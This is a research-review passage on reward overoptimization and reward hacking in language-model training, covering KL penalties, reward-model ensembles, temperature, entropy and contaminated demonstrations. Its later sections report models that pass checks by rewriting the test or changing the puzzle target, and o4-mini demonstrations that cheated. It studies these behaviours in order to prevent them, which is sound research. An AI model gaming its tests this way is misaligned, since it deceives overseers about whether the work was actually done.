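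The amount of data limits Δ because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so picking a response outside the comparisons yields only an average reward. The policy can at best find the highest of about 2pM normal draws, so Δ ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The lower ceiling limits the gain. Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to this limit. They rank a small set of about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair, then choose the best suitable response that the budget allows. When the budget and the data are large, the result is within a factor of about √2 of the limit.

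Suppose log M and K are both 9, and leave out p and the constants.

| | K = 9 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| log M = 9 (about 8,100 comparisons) | 3 | 3 |
| log M = 16 (about 8.9 million comparisons) | 3 | 4 |

Collecting about a thousand times as much data does not increase the gain on its own, and neither does allowing a larger KL budget. Making both changes raises the gain from 3 to 4. An engineer who started from the first cell and tried each change separately would conclude that neither data nor KL strength mattered.

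Unlike Gao's law, this one never reverses the effect of KL strength. At worst, extra KL budget has no effect on gold reward. The proxy in the proof is the average gold reward that the comparisons imply for each response, so a policy that raises this average cannot lower its expected gold reward. Reward models trained in practice don't estimate this average perfectly.

#### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts, applied best-of-N with many values of N, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy achieved. They repeated the measurement with best-of-N replaced by reweighting the sampled responses according to the closed-form optimum described earlier.

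For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0 percent for log M, 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. These results rule out fast growth with data, but they do not distinguish √log M from log M for this proxy. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, √log M fitted significantly better. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noise-free ones, √log M explained 94.7 to 96.3 percent of the variation.

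These fits test how the peak grows with data, but not the whole formula, in which K can also be the limit. The experiment crossed the amount of data with the strength of optimization, including the KL coefficient in the reweighted version. Because it selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, the results leave out anything that happens during reinforcement learning.

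The law suggests letting the policy move further when a team collects more preference data. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats of KL distance (nats are units based on natural logarithms), or half that if the team relies on the constructed policy instead of the ceiling. The starting value can't be calculated from the law because p is unknown for real prompts.

### Ensembles with a small KL penalty

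A team can also improve the reward signal by combining several reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained five copies of a reward model on the same data with different random seeds. In one version the policy received the lowest of the five scores, and in another it received their average minus a multiple of their variance. Both versions reduce the reward for responses on which the copies disagree.

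They crossed these methods with several KL coefficients in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and flipped a quarter of the preference labels to simulate disagreement among annotators. Without a KL penalty, the two ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. With a coefficient of 0.01, the ensembles stopped overoptimization with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to stop it, which restricted the policy so much that its final gold reward was lower.

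The ensembles did at least as well as a single reward model at every coefficient, and their advantage was largest when the penalty was small. Coste and colleagues measured this interaction in actual policy training, but it doesn't necessarily change the choice of coefficient. If the aim is the highest final gold reward rather than avoiding any decline, the best coefficient they tried was 0.01 for both the single models and the two ensembles. A plain average of the five scores did best at 0.1.

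Ensembles don't always help. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) tested the version with a variance penalty on summaries of Reddit posts. A gold model preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones only 6 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for training with a single reward model. Using larger reward models in the ensemble made no difference. This study used three reward models instead of five, and a different task and algorithm, and either study's result may depend on such details.

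### Errors that a KL penalty cannot contain

Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, expected gold reward always rises with proxy reward. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variances, for example, each additional point of proxy reward raises expected gold reward by half a point. Such noise makes optimization less effective, but it can't explain a decline in gold reward. Gao and colleagues suspect that the decline comes mostly from responses unlike any the reward model saw in training.

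Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if the reward model's error has a heavy tail, a policy can earn unlimited proxy reward while staying close to its starting point and gaining nothing in gold reward. A heavy tail means that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger.

Suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t², and the policy raises the share of such responses to 1/√t. For t = 10,000, the share rises from one in 100 million to 1 percent, which adds more than 100 points of proxy reward at a KL distance of only 0.13. For t = 1,000,000, the share is only 0.1 percent, but the gain exceeds 1,000 points and the KL distance falls to 0.02. The quality of the other 99.9 percent of responses does not change. As t grows, the reward rises without limit and the penalty shrinks toward zero, so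 no KL coefficient prevents the exploit.

If the reward model's error has a light tail, a large enough KL coefficient can make the penalty outweigh the reward gained by exploiting that error. For example, if the error exceeds t with probability exp(−t), increasing the share of such responses to a small number s raises the average reward by about s·t points and the KL divergence by about s·t nats.

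Raising the KL coefficient may therefore stop reward hacking with one reward model and have no effect with another, even if both are equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. When Kwa et al. tested open reward models, the reward tails looked light, so the proof shows what could happen with other possible rewards more than it describes those models.

### A crossed comparison on math problems

Some of the clearest evidence comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), in which Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues mainly aimed to replace the KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using rewards from either a program that checked the final answer or a small language model that saw the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. They put both scores on the same scale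 and used each source with no KL penalty and with a KL coefficient of 0.05. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Policy | Source of reward | No penalty | KL coefficient 0.05 | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Program | 52.1 | 44.2 | −7.9 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Language model | 20.7 | 24.2 | +3.5 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Program | 72.9 | 72.4 | −0.5 |
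| 1.5 billion parameters | Language model | 1.9 | 55.5 | +53.6 |

The language model was the poorer reward because policies learned to raise its scores by adding surplus brackets and invented tags. Without a KL penalty, the larger policy ended up solving almost none of the problems, down from 37.5 percent before training. The penalty prevented this collapse. When the program provided the reward, there was no collapse to prevent, and the penalty limited the smaller policy's improvement.

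The interaction is 11.4 points for the smaller policy and 54.1 for the larger one. Ackermann's team ran the smaller policy three times in each condition, and the standard error of its interaction, estimated from the spread of the results, is about 2.5 points. The reversal of sign is less certain, because the gain of 3.5 could be chance, and the results for the larger policy come from single runs. Neither reward was a model trained on human preferences. Still, the experiment varied reward quality and the KL coefficient separately, with the scale held constant, and the effect of the penalty changed a great deal.

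### Replacing the KL penalty

Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks, where a small change to a response greatly increases the proxy reward. If the true quality of responses changes gradually, a sharp peak must be an error in the proxy reward. Their gradient regularization replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, the vector that shows how to change the policy's parameters to increase reward. This steers training toward flat regions. To save compute, they estimate the penalty's effect by calculating the gradient twice, the second time with slightly shifted parameters.

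The theory assumes that responses vary continuously, which text does not, and the method does not protect against regions that are flat but wrong. In a test with reward models trained on preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano, the method beat the KL penalty at all three model sizes. With 3 billion parameters, for example, its win rate was 59.2 percent, compared with 52.8 percent for the KL penalty.

Ackermann's team then repeated the whole pipeline for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, giving three versions with different reward models. They also tried reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but regularly replace the reference policy with the current one. Resets scored 2.8 and 0.5 points below the ordinary KL penalty in two versions, but 3.9 points above it in the version with the most accurate reward model. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in all three. The ranking of methods may therefore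 depend on the reward model, but each repetition also changed the starting policy and the preference data, and the team retuned every method each time.

The resets also test how far the closed-form optimum applies. In theory, k rounds of training with a given KL coefficient produce the same policy as one round with the coefficient divided by k. A run with a coefficient of 0.3 and five rounds should therefore match one with 0.06 and no resets. The two reached a similar proxy reward, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. The quality of the policy therefore depends on the path training takes, not only on the ratio of reward to KL coefficient. The resets also gave more gold reward at a given KL distance than any fixed coefficient that Ackermann's team tried, so Gao's finding that only distance matters does not extend to this method.

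A team that replaces the KL penalty with gradient regularization still has to tune the regularization strength. Ackermann and colleagues had to adjust it in their RLHF experiments, just as they had to adjust the KL coefficient.

### Updates that a small error would reverse

Ono and colleagues kept the KL penalty and tried to make each training step depend less on the reward model's weakest judgments. Their algorithm samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts their average reward from each response's reward to get its advantage, A. Training makes a response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Reward hacking can follow when errors in the reward model give A the wrong sign.

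For each response they calculate how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip the sign of the advantage:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Here h is the vector that the reward model computes for the response just before its final score, and h̄ is the average of these vectors over the group. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a threshold. A response with Δ = 2ε gets half its usual weight, one with Δ = ε gets none, and one with Δ = ε/2 gets a weight of −1, which reverses the update.

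On the Reddit task with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the new method raised the win rate from 21 to 60 percent at a KL coefficient of 0.01. It also did better at 0.005. At 0.001, gold reward collapsed with or without the method. The method's benefit therefore depends on a large enough KL penalty, and a team that removed the penalty before trying the method would have concluded that it didn't help.

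The benefit also depends on the reward model. The next table gives win rates with the threshold set to reverse the updates from 40 percent of the responses in each batch.

| Preference pairs | Pythia, ordinary training | Pythia, new method | Qwen, ordinary training | Qwen, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 21.0 | 60.0 | 66.9 | 60.1 |
| About 580,000 | 63.3 | 66.4 | 94.5 | 94.3 |
| About 1.2 million | 55.3 | 77.9 | 94.3 | 90.4 |
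| 2.3 million | 64.1 | 43.0 | 95.3 | 96.9 |

With Pythia, the method gains 39 points with the least data and loses 21 with the most, by which point the reward model had begun to overfit. This pattern does not appear with Qwen. The reversal needs confirmation, because all the rows except the first come from single runs and the Pythia results do not change steadily with the amount of data. Ono and colleagues also retuned the KL coefficient for each amount of data. That was sensible for comparing methods at their best, but the table therefore cannot show how the effect of a fixed KL coefficient changes with the reward model.

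A smaller experiment with Pythia crossed the new method with regular retraining of the reward model on the policy's latest responses. Ordinary training reached 21.0 percent, retraining alone 57.6, the new method alone 60.0 and both together 62.3. If the separate gains had added up, the combination would have reached 96.6 percent. The two methods seem to fix much of the same problem, so a team that already uses one would probably gain little from adding the other. The runs with retraining used only one seed each.

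### What a crossed RLHF experiment would have to show

To settle the question for RLHF, researchers would need to train policies with at least two reward models of known quality, using the same three or more KL coefficients for each. The runs should all start from the same policy, since a reward model that is accurate for one policy's responses may be poor for another's. The runs should also leave out entropy bonuses, which reward a policy for staying unpredictable and so restrain it in addition to the KL penalty.

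Before attributing a change in the effect of KL strength to reward model quality, researchers would have to rule out a difference in the scale of the scores. Rescaling a reward model's scores could not reverse the effect of the KL coefficient in the earlier example with two possible responses, but it can when gold reward rises and then falls with KL distance. If one reward model gives scores three times as large as the other's, its policies move further at the same coefficient. They may then be past the peak while the other model's policies are still short of it, even if the two models rank every response identically. Researchers should therefore plot gold reward against KL distance as well as against the coefficient. If the KL distance curves peak at different distances, the reward models differ in quality. If they coincide, only the scale differs, and dividing the scores by a constant corrects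 for it.

To be detected, the interaction would also have to exceed the noise. When Ono and colleagues repeated ordinary training on the Reddit task with new starting policies, preference data and reward models, the win rate varied with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With that much variation and three runs for each of four combinations, the standard error of the interaction is 6.2 points. Twelve runs could reliably detect only an interaction of more than about 12 points. Halving the standard error would take 48 runs.

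If the same KL coefficient works best with every reward model, as it did for the single models and the two cautious ensembles that Coste and colleagues tested, a team can tune it once and reuse it. If a better reward model needs a different coefficient, the experiment should report both the interaction and how much gold reward a team would lose by keeping the old coefficient, because that loss determines whether it is worth retuning every time the reward model changes.

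## Whether sampling temperature acts independently of the other settings

Sampling temperature interacts with the KL coefficient and the reward model, so engineers cannot assume that they can tune it separately. The formula for the optimal RLHF policy does not include temperature, but engineers have to sample from the policy at some temperature, and adding it to the formula shows how it combines with the other settings.

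### Temperature and the KL coefficient in theory

Sampling whole responses at temperature T raises the probability of each response to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the closed-form optimum, this gives a distribution proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(1/T) · exp(r(x,y)/(βT))

In the reward term, the temperature and the KL coefficient β appear only as a product, so halving either one amplifies differences in reward equally. But the temperature also changes the weight of the reference policy, and β does not. The log-odds of response a over response b are

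(1/T) · [log(π_ref(a|x)/π_ref(b|x)) + (r(x,a) − r(x,b))/β]

Suppose the policy can give two responses to a prompt, one that hacks the reward and one that answers honestly. The reference policy hacks 10 percent of the time, and the reward model scores the hack 1 point higher. The table gives the hack rate in percent.

| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Effect of halving T |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 23 | 8 | −15 |
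| β = 0.4 | 58 | 65 | +7 |

The interaction between temperature and β is 22 points, and the effect of temperature changes sign at β = 0.46. Lowering the temperature favors whichever response is already more likely, which is the honest answer at β = 1 and the hack at β = 0.4. If the reward model scored the hack only half a point higher than the honest answer, the sign would change at β = 0.23, so the effect of temperature also depends on the reward model.

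The hack rate can change even when the product βT stays constant. With β = 0.5 and T = 1, the policy hacks 45 percent of the time. With β = 1 and T = 0.5, it hacks only 8 percent of the time. The two rates would match only if the reference policy were equally likely to give either response.

A model that hacks on most prompts should therefore hack even more at low temperature. The hack rate of one model in *Countdown-Code* (2026) rose from 85.0 percent at temperature 1 to 96.3 percent when it always chose the most likely token.

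### Tokens instead of whole responses

Language models apply temperature to one token at a time, which only approximates the formula. After each token, the model rescales the probabilities of the possible next tokens by a factor that depends on the text so far. These factors differ between responses, so they don't cancel when we compare two responses.

Applying temperature to whole responses can give very different results from applying it token by token when one kind of response has many possible wordings. Suppose a policy starts an honest solution with probability 0.6 and a hack with probability 0.4. The honest solution has six equally likely wordings, each with an overall probability of 0.1, and the hack has only one. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 over whole responses squares these probabilities, giving 0.16 for the hack and a total of 0.06 for the honest wordings. After normalization,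 the hack's share rises from 40 to 73 percent. Applying the same temperature token by token squares 0.6 and 0.4 at the first choice, so the hack's share falls to 31 percent.

### Training temperature and evaluation temperature

Sampling temperature during training affects which responses receive a score, and therefore what the policy learns. At evaluation, it affects only how engineers sample from the finished policy.

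How this changes the optimum depends on the training program. A program that fully corrected for the sampling temperature and ran to convergence would reach the same policy at any temperature. Suppose instead that the program divides by the training temperature whenever it calculates probabilities, for the reference policy as well as the policy in training. It then optimizes the policy as sampled at T, and the optimal log-odds at that temperature are the reference policy's log-odds divided by T, plus the reward gap divided by β. Multiplying by T gives the log-odds of the same policy at temperature 1:

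log(π_ref(a|x)/π_ref(b|x)) + T·(r(x,a) − r(x,b))/β

A lower training temperature then has the same effect as a larger KL coefficient. In the example with β = 0.4, halving the evaluation temperature raises the hack rate from 58 to 65 percent. Halving the training temperature while keeping the evaluation temperature at 1 lowers the hack rate from 58 to 28 percent. An engineer who changes both temperatures at once may see little change, or a change that neither would cause alone.

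Real runs stop before convergence, so the training temperature can also affect which hacks the policy discovers. If a hack has a probability of 0.1 percent at temperature 1 and competes with a single honest response, raising the temperature to 1.2 makes it about three times as frequent. More varied sampling could make hacking start sooner if the reward has a loophole, or help the policy find correct solutions if the reward is sound.

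A policy can also do well only under the conditions in which it trained. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) describes a run in which evaluation accuracy fell from about 75 to 58.4 percent while training accuracy stayed high. The paper calls this reward hacking and links it to the difference between sampling in training and the standard decoding used at evaluation. The same pattern would appear if the policy's performance did not carry over from one sampling method to another, which can happen even when the reward has no flaw.

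### Entropy collapse

Most experiments on training temperature measure entropy, the spread of the policy's choices. For the next token, entropy equals −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary. It is zero if the policy always picks the same token and 0.69 if it is evenly split between two. Entropy often falls close to zero during RLVR, which researchers call entropy collapse. Most of these studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which learns by comparing several responses to the same prompt and so learns little when the responses are nearly identical.

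In *SCOPE-RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems and found that raising the temperature did not by itself stop entropy from declining, which it did steadily at every temperature they tried. They then added 64 responses to the usual 4,096 per update, sampling the extra ones at a high or low temperature and restricting them to either correct or incorrect answers.

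| Extra responses | High temperature | Low temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Entropy rises | Entropy falls faster |
| Incorrect | Entropy falls faster | Entropy rises, reward collapses |

Training makes correct responses more likely. Correct responses sampled at a high temperature include many that the policy would otherwise rarely give, so reinforcing them makes its outputs more varied. Those sampled at a low temperature are mostly ones the policy already gives often, so reinforcing them makes its outputs even less varied. Both effects reverse for incorrect responses, because training makes those less likely. Sampling everything at the same temperature mixes these opposing effects, which may be why changing the overall temperature did so little.

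Wang and colleagues turned this into a method that adds only correct responses and adjusts the temperature at which they are sampled between 0.8 and 1.2 to keep entropy near a target. Their ablations nearly form a factorial design. The table gives average accuracy on seven math benchmarks.

| | Correct and incorrect responses | Correct responses only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary temperature | 51.6 | 51.3 |
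| Adjusted temperature | 51.6 | 54.8 |

Neither change helps alone, but together they add 3.2 points. Someone testing one change at a time from the baseline would have rejected both. The top left result comes from ordinary GRPO without the 64 extra responses, but their absence should make little difference. Each result comes from one training run.

When Wang's team reweighted the extra responses to correct for their sampling temperature, entropy declined again. This fits the theory that training temperature should not matter once it is fully corrected for.

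The study shows that the effect of temperature can reverse, but the factor it depended on was whether an answer was correct, not the KL coefficient or the quality of the reward. The study also provides little evidence about reward hacking. Of the four entropy targets, 0.5 gave the highest accuracy, and both lower and higher targets did worse, so more entropy is not always better even for accuracy.

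### How the starting model affects the best temperature

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems at three temperatures, using the same starting model each time. They also tested the starting model at each temperature, which separates the effect of temperature in training from its effect in testing. The accuracies below are percentages on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

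| Temperature | Starting model, tested at this temperature | After training at this temperature | Entropy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 62.0 | 64.6 | Starts near 0.15, stays below 0.2 |
| 0.85 | 62.0 | 67.6 | Rises from 0.26 to 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 61.2 | 65.3 | Falls from 0.4 to 0.22 |

Changing the evaluation temperature moved accuracy by at most 0.8 points, while changing the training temperature moved it by 3.0. Averages over 64 attempts per problem have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points on this benchmark, so the 3-point gap is probably more than sampling error. It could still reflect chance differences between single training runs. A team that tested only training temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 would have found almost no difference and missed the better value between them. On AIME 2025, training at 0.85 and at 1.0 gave 56.8 and 56.7 percent, so the peak does not appear on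 every test.

From these and other trials, Liu and colleagues derived a rule of thumb: choose the training temperature that keeps entropy, measured at that temperature, around 0.3. A model that starts out more certain of its answers would need a higher temperature. If the rule is right, changing the demonstrations can change the best temperature, because the demonstrations shape the starting model. This interaction is inferred from the rule, because the three-way comparison used only one starting model and the team's comparison of different starting models did not cross them with temperature. None of the runs used a KL penalty.

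Other work suggests that the best temperature varies even within a run. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) reports GRPO runs at fixed temperatures of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, and calculates the temperature that would have made each response most likely. These calculated temperatures clustered around different values for responses that scored above their group's average than for those below it. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026), a policy that learned to set its own temperature for each prompt, token position and stage of training reasoned better than policies with fixed or scheduled temperatures. The best single temperature may therefore be a compromise that depends on the prompts in the data mix. Both papers concern RLVR, and these results are about finding good responses, not about hacking.

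### Clipping

Entropy also depends on clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on each policy update. Both algorithms often make several updates from one batch of responses. For each token, they compare its new probability with the one it had when the policy generated the batch. Once a token in a good response has become, say, 20 percent more likely, the upper bound stops training from raising its probability further. The lower bound stops training from further reducing the probability of a token in a bad response once it has fallen too far.

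In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the upper clipping bound lowers entropy and the lower bound raises it. This is because the upper bound often stops unlikely tokens from gaining probability, while the lower bound stops them from losing more. With both bounds at 20 percent, the upper one had the larger effect, and entropy fell even when the rewards were random.

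They also ran a two-by-two comparison. After one update of a 3-billion-parameter model, they copied its complete state and ran the second update with neither bound, each bound alone, or both. The lower bound raised entropy by 0.00054 without the upper bound and by 0.00064 with it. The upper bound lowered entropy by 0.00157 without the lower bound and by 0.00148 with it. The interaction is about 0.0001, so the two effects are nearly additive. This is good evidence that the bounds act almost independently over a single update, but small interactions could build up over hundreds of updates.

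The upper clipping bound and the number of updates per batch also interact strongly. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested two bounds, each with one, two or four updates per batch. Entropy fell with the usual bound of 20 percent and rose with a bound of 28 percent, and in both cases more updates made it change faster. An engineer therefore could not predict the direction of the change from the number of updates alone.

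Even if two settings interact in their effect on entropy, the interaction may not matter for performance. In the same experiment, more updates per batch improved average accuracy on the math tests by less than 1 percentage point. Across tasks, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy ranged from −0.89 on coding problems to 0.63 on following instructions. Entropy is therefore a poor substitute for measuring accuracy, and there is even less reason to use it as a measure of hacking.

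Park's team kept the temperature at 1.0, so their clipping results don't show whether temperature and clipping interact. They show only that temperature, which an engineer might raise to prevent entropy collapse, is one of several settings that affect entropy. The clipping bounds still pushed entropy in the same directions when the team repeated its main comparison with a small KL penalty.

### An entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty

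If low entropy were the problem in RLHF, rewarding high entropy might prevent overoptimization. When an entropy bonus with weight α replaces the KL penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/α). This is the same as the optimum under a KL penalty with coefficient α and a reference policy that gives every response equal probability. Sampling whole responses at temperature T makes the distribution proportional to exp(r/(αT)), so temperature and the coefficient are interchangeable here.

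Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested the entropy bonus on summaries of Reddit posts, using learned reward models and Pythia policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, training with a KL coefficient of 0.05 stayed stable at every size, but all three models quickly overoptimized with the entropy bonus. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest and largest models trained stably with the bonus, but the middle one overoptimized at all six bonus weights, and lowering the learning rate further did not help.

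In the stable runs of the smallest model, setting the weight of the entropy bonus to zero worked about as well, so the lower learning rate, not the bonus, had prevented the failure. Çağatan and Akgün explain that the KL penalty differs from the bonus because it grows as the policy drifts from the reference policy and pulls it back, whereas the bonus rewards any response that is unlikely under the policy, however bad it is.

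They also reversed the sign, rewarding the policy for low entropy. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, this prevented overoptimization in the smallest model with suitable weights, but no weight gave stable improvement in the middle one, even at lower learning rates. The effect of the entropy term may therefore depend on model size. However, each configuration had only one run, so chance could explain why only the middle size failed.

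This study is the closest of these to ordinary RLHF, and it measured overoptimization directly. However, it kept the sampling temperature at 0.7 throughout training and used only one learning rate for the KL runs. The results show that encouraging varied responses is no substitute for a KL penalty, but not how temperature would change either method.

### Evidence for near independence

The best support for treating temperature separately comes from Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems with four rewards based on the model's confidence in its own output. The model could exploit all four. In the main runs, the policies became more confident whether or not their answers were right, and the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 or fewer.

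The team varied temperature with each reward. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved at the end of training.

| Reward | T = 0.8 | T = 1.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 12.8 | 11.0 | −1.8 |
| Token entropy | 12.8 | 11.7 | −1.1 |
| Trajectory entropy | 12.9 | 12.1 | −0.8 |
| Probability disparity | 13.4 | 11.8 | −1.6 |

The higher temperature was slightly worse with every reward, and the four differences were within 1 point of one another, which suggests that temperature and reward do not always interact strongly. No temperature prevented the collapse, so an engineer who varied temperature to find the cause would correctly conclude that it lay elsewhere.

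The agreement may partly reflect how similar the rewards are, since all four reward confidence. Jin, Zhao and colleagues report no temperature sweep for the test-suite reward, under which training did not collapse, so the experiment does not compare a good reward with a bad one. The runs also stopped at different steps while accuracy was still changing, which could create or hide differences of this size. The final accuracies do not support the paper's recommendation of high temperatures.

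In separate runs, the team added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 at temperature 1.0. The policies still collapsed, although with two of the rewards their final accuracy was the highest of any setting tried. No run at temperature 0.8 or 1.2 had a KL penalty, so the experiment cannot show whether the penalty changes how much temperature matters.

### The smallest experiment that would settle it

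A brief search found no 2026 experiment that crosses temperature with KL strength or reward quality while measuring reward hacking, though one may exist. The smallest useful design would test all eight combinations of two training temperatures, two KL coefficients and two reward models, one of them known to be exploitable. Four balanced runs would be too few, because each two-way interaction would be aliased with a main effect.

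The earlier precautions for crossing reward models with KL coefficients apply here too, and all the runs should have the same length and clipping bounds. Researchers should score each finished policy at several evaluation temperatures, which requires no further training. They need to measure gold reward as well as hack rate, because the hack rate may stay near zero at every temperature when the reward model is sound, distorting the apparent size of an interaction. The KL distance would show whether temperature acts only by changing how far the policy moves.

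With three runs per combination, the experiment takes 24 runs. If runs vary as much as they did when Ono and colleagues repeated their RLHF training, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, each two-way interaction would have a standard error of 4.4 points. The experiment would then have about an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction of 12 points, well below the 22 points in the two-response example. Adding a third temperature would reduce the risk of missing a peak like the one at 0.85, but would raise the total to 36 runs.

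An RLVR version could use the same checking program with its loophole open or closed. Deng and colleagues trained a small model on programming problems in about 13 GPU-hours per run, so 24 runs of that size would take roughly 320 GPU-hours. If the effect of temperature on gold reward were nearly the same in all four combinations of KL coefficient and reward, a team could tune temperature once and keep it fixed while looking for the cause of a failure. If the effect changed sign, as in the example, the team would need to retest the temperature whenever it changed the KL coefficient.

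## Whether the data mix decides if optimization leads to hacking

The demonstrations a model learns from can determine whether reinforcement learning later leads to hacking. In one RLVR experiment, removing fewer than 200 bad examples from about 15,600 cut the final hack rate from 96 percent to almost zero. The evidence from RLHF is less direct and comes partly from theory.

### Contaminated demonstrations

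*Countdown-Code*, published in March 2026, uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model receives two files, one for its solution and one with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can pass by solving the puzzle, by changing the target or the numbers, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. Checking the model's expression against the original puzzle gives an exact gold reward.

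OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations and sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. The researchers kept every demonstration that passed the test, a common way to filter such data, so the cheating examples stayed in and made up about 1.2 percent of the 15,599 demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the test without solving the puzzle.

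| Fine-tuning | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Demonstrations without the hacking examples | Not reported | Near 0 |
| Demonstrations with 1.2 percent hacking examples | Near 0 | 96.3 |

Neither the contaminated demonstrations nor reinforcement learning produced much hacking alone, so almost all of the 96 points came from their interaction. An engineer who tested the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning would probably have missed the problem.

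The middle row also rules out the explanation that any fine-tuning on puzzle solutions makes the model easier to push into hacking. The model fine-tuned on the clean demonstrations went through the same reinforcement learning and solved about 78 percent of the puzzles, more than in any other condition. The clean set was about 1 percent smaller and lacked some puzzles that o4-mini had failed to solve, but these differences are probably too small to explain the result. The researchers ran this control for only one model.

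#### Exceptions among the models

The result does not hold for every model. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack without any contaminated demonstrations. Among the models that didn't, contaminated fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B behave much like Qwen2.5-7B, but hacking rates stayed below 20 percent for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all. The effect of the demonstrations therefore depends on the model, but the experiment doesn't show which property of the model matters.

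A second experiment tested whether the smaller models had seen too few bad examples. It fixed the number of demonstrations at 2,000 and replaced 5, 10 or 20 percent of them with hacking examples. The table gives approximate hack rates late in reinforcement learning.

| Model | 5 percent contaminated | 10 or 20 percent contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40 | 45 to 52 |
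| Qwen2.5-3B | 19 | 45 to 52 |

With the amount of data fixed, a larger share of hacking examples made hacking start earlier, and in the two Qwen models it also raised the final rate. The share seems to matter more than the count. Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate stayed below 20 percent when it trained on about 190 hacking examples in the large set, but reached 80 percent after only 100 in the small set. The model also trained for different lengths of time on the two sets, so this comparison is only suggestive.

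The experiment had no run with 0 percent contamination, which would have been especially useful for Qwen2.5-3B. That model hacked about 60 percent of the time after reinforcement learning alone, but only 19 percent after demonstrations that were 5 percent contaminated. The honest demonstrations may have reduced its hacking despite the contaminated ones. If so, adding the same kind of demonstrations can raise hacking in one model and lower it in another.

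#### What the models learned from the bad examples

*Countdown-Code* also compares two of the hacking models at two evaluation temperatures.

| Model and training | Hack rate at T = 0 (%) | Hack rate at T = 1 (%) | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, contaminated demonstrations and reinforcement learning | 96.3 | 85.0 | Rewrites the test |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning only | 60.7 | 60.0 | Changes the target |

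The smaller model is barely sensitive to temperature, unlike the larger one. The researchers attribute this difference to training history and suggest that the demonstrations made the larger model settle on a single stereotyped exploit. But the models also differ in size and training method. The researchers updated all of the smaller model's weights but trained the larger one with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. The table therefore cannot show that contaminated demonstrations make hacking more sensitive to temperature.

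The smaller model's rate may also be steady because it hacks on nearly every puzzle it cannot solve and answers the others honestly. Its choice on each puzzle would then be almost certain, so lowering the temperature would have little effect.

The larger model overrode the test, as o4-mini had done in some demonstrations, while the smaller model found its own exploit. An engineer who finds an exploit in a trained model can quickly check whether it came from the demonstrations by searching them for the same exploit.

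The bad examples led to frequent hacking only when the reward also had a loophole. The researchers started from the same contaminated model and subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward whenever they detected a hack. This kept the hack rate below 20 percent, while the share of puzzles solved kept rising. Larger penalties worked better. Either cleaning the demonstrations or penalizing hacks prevented most of the failure.

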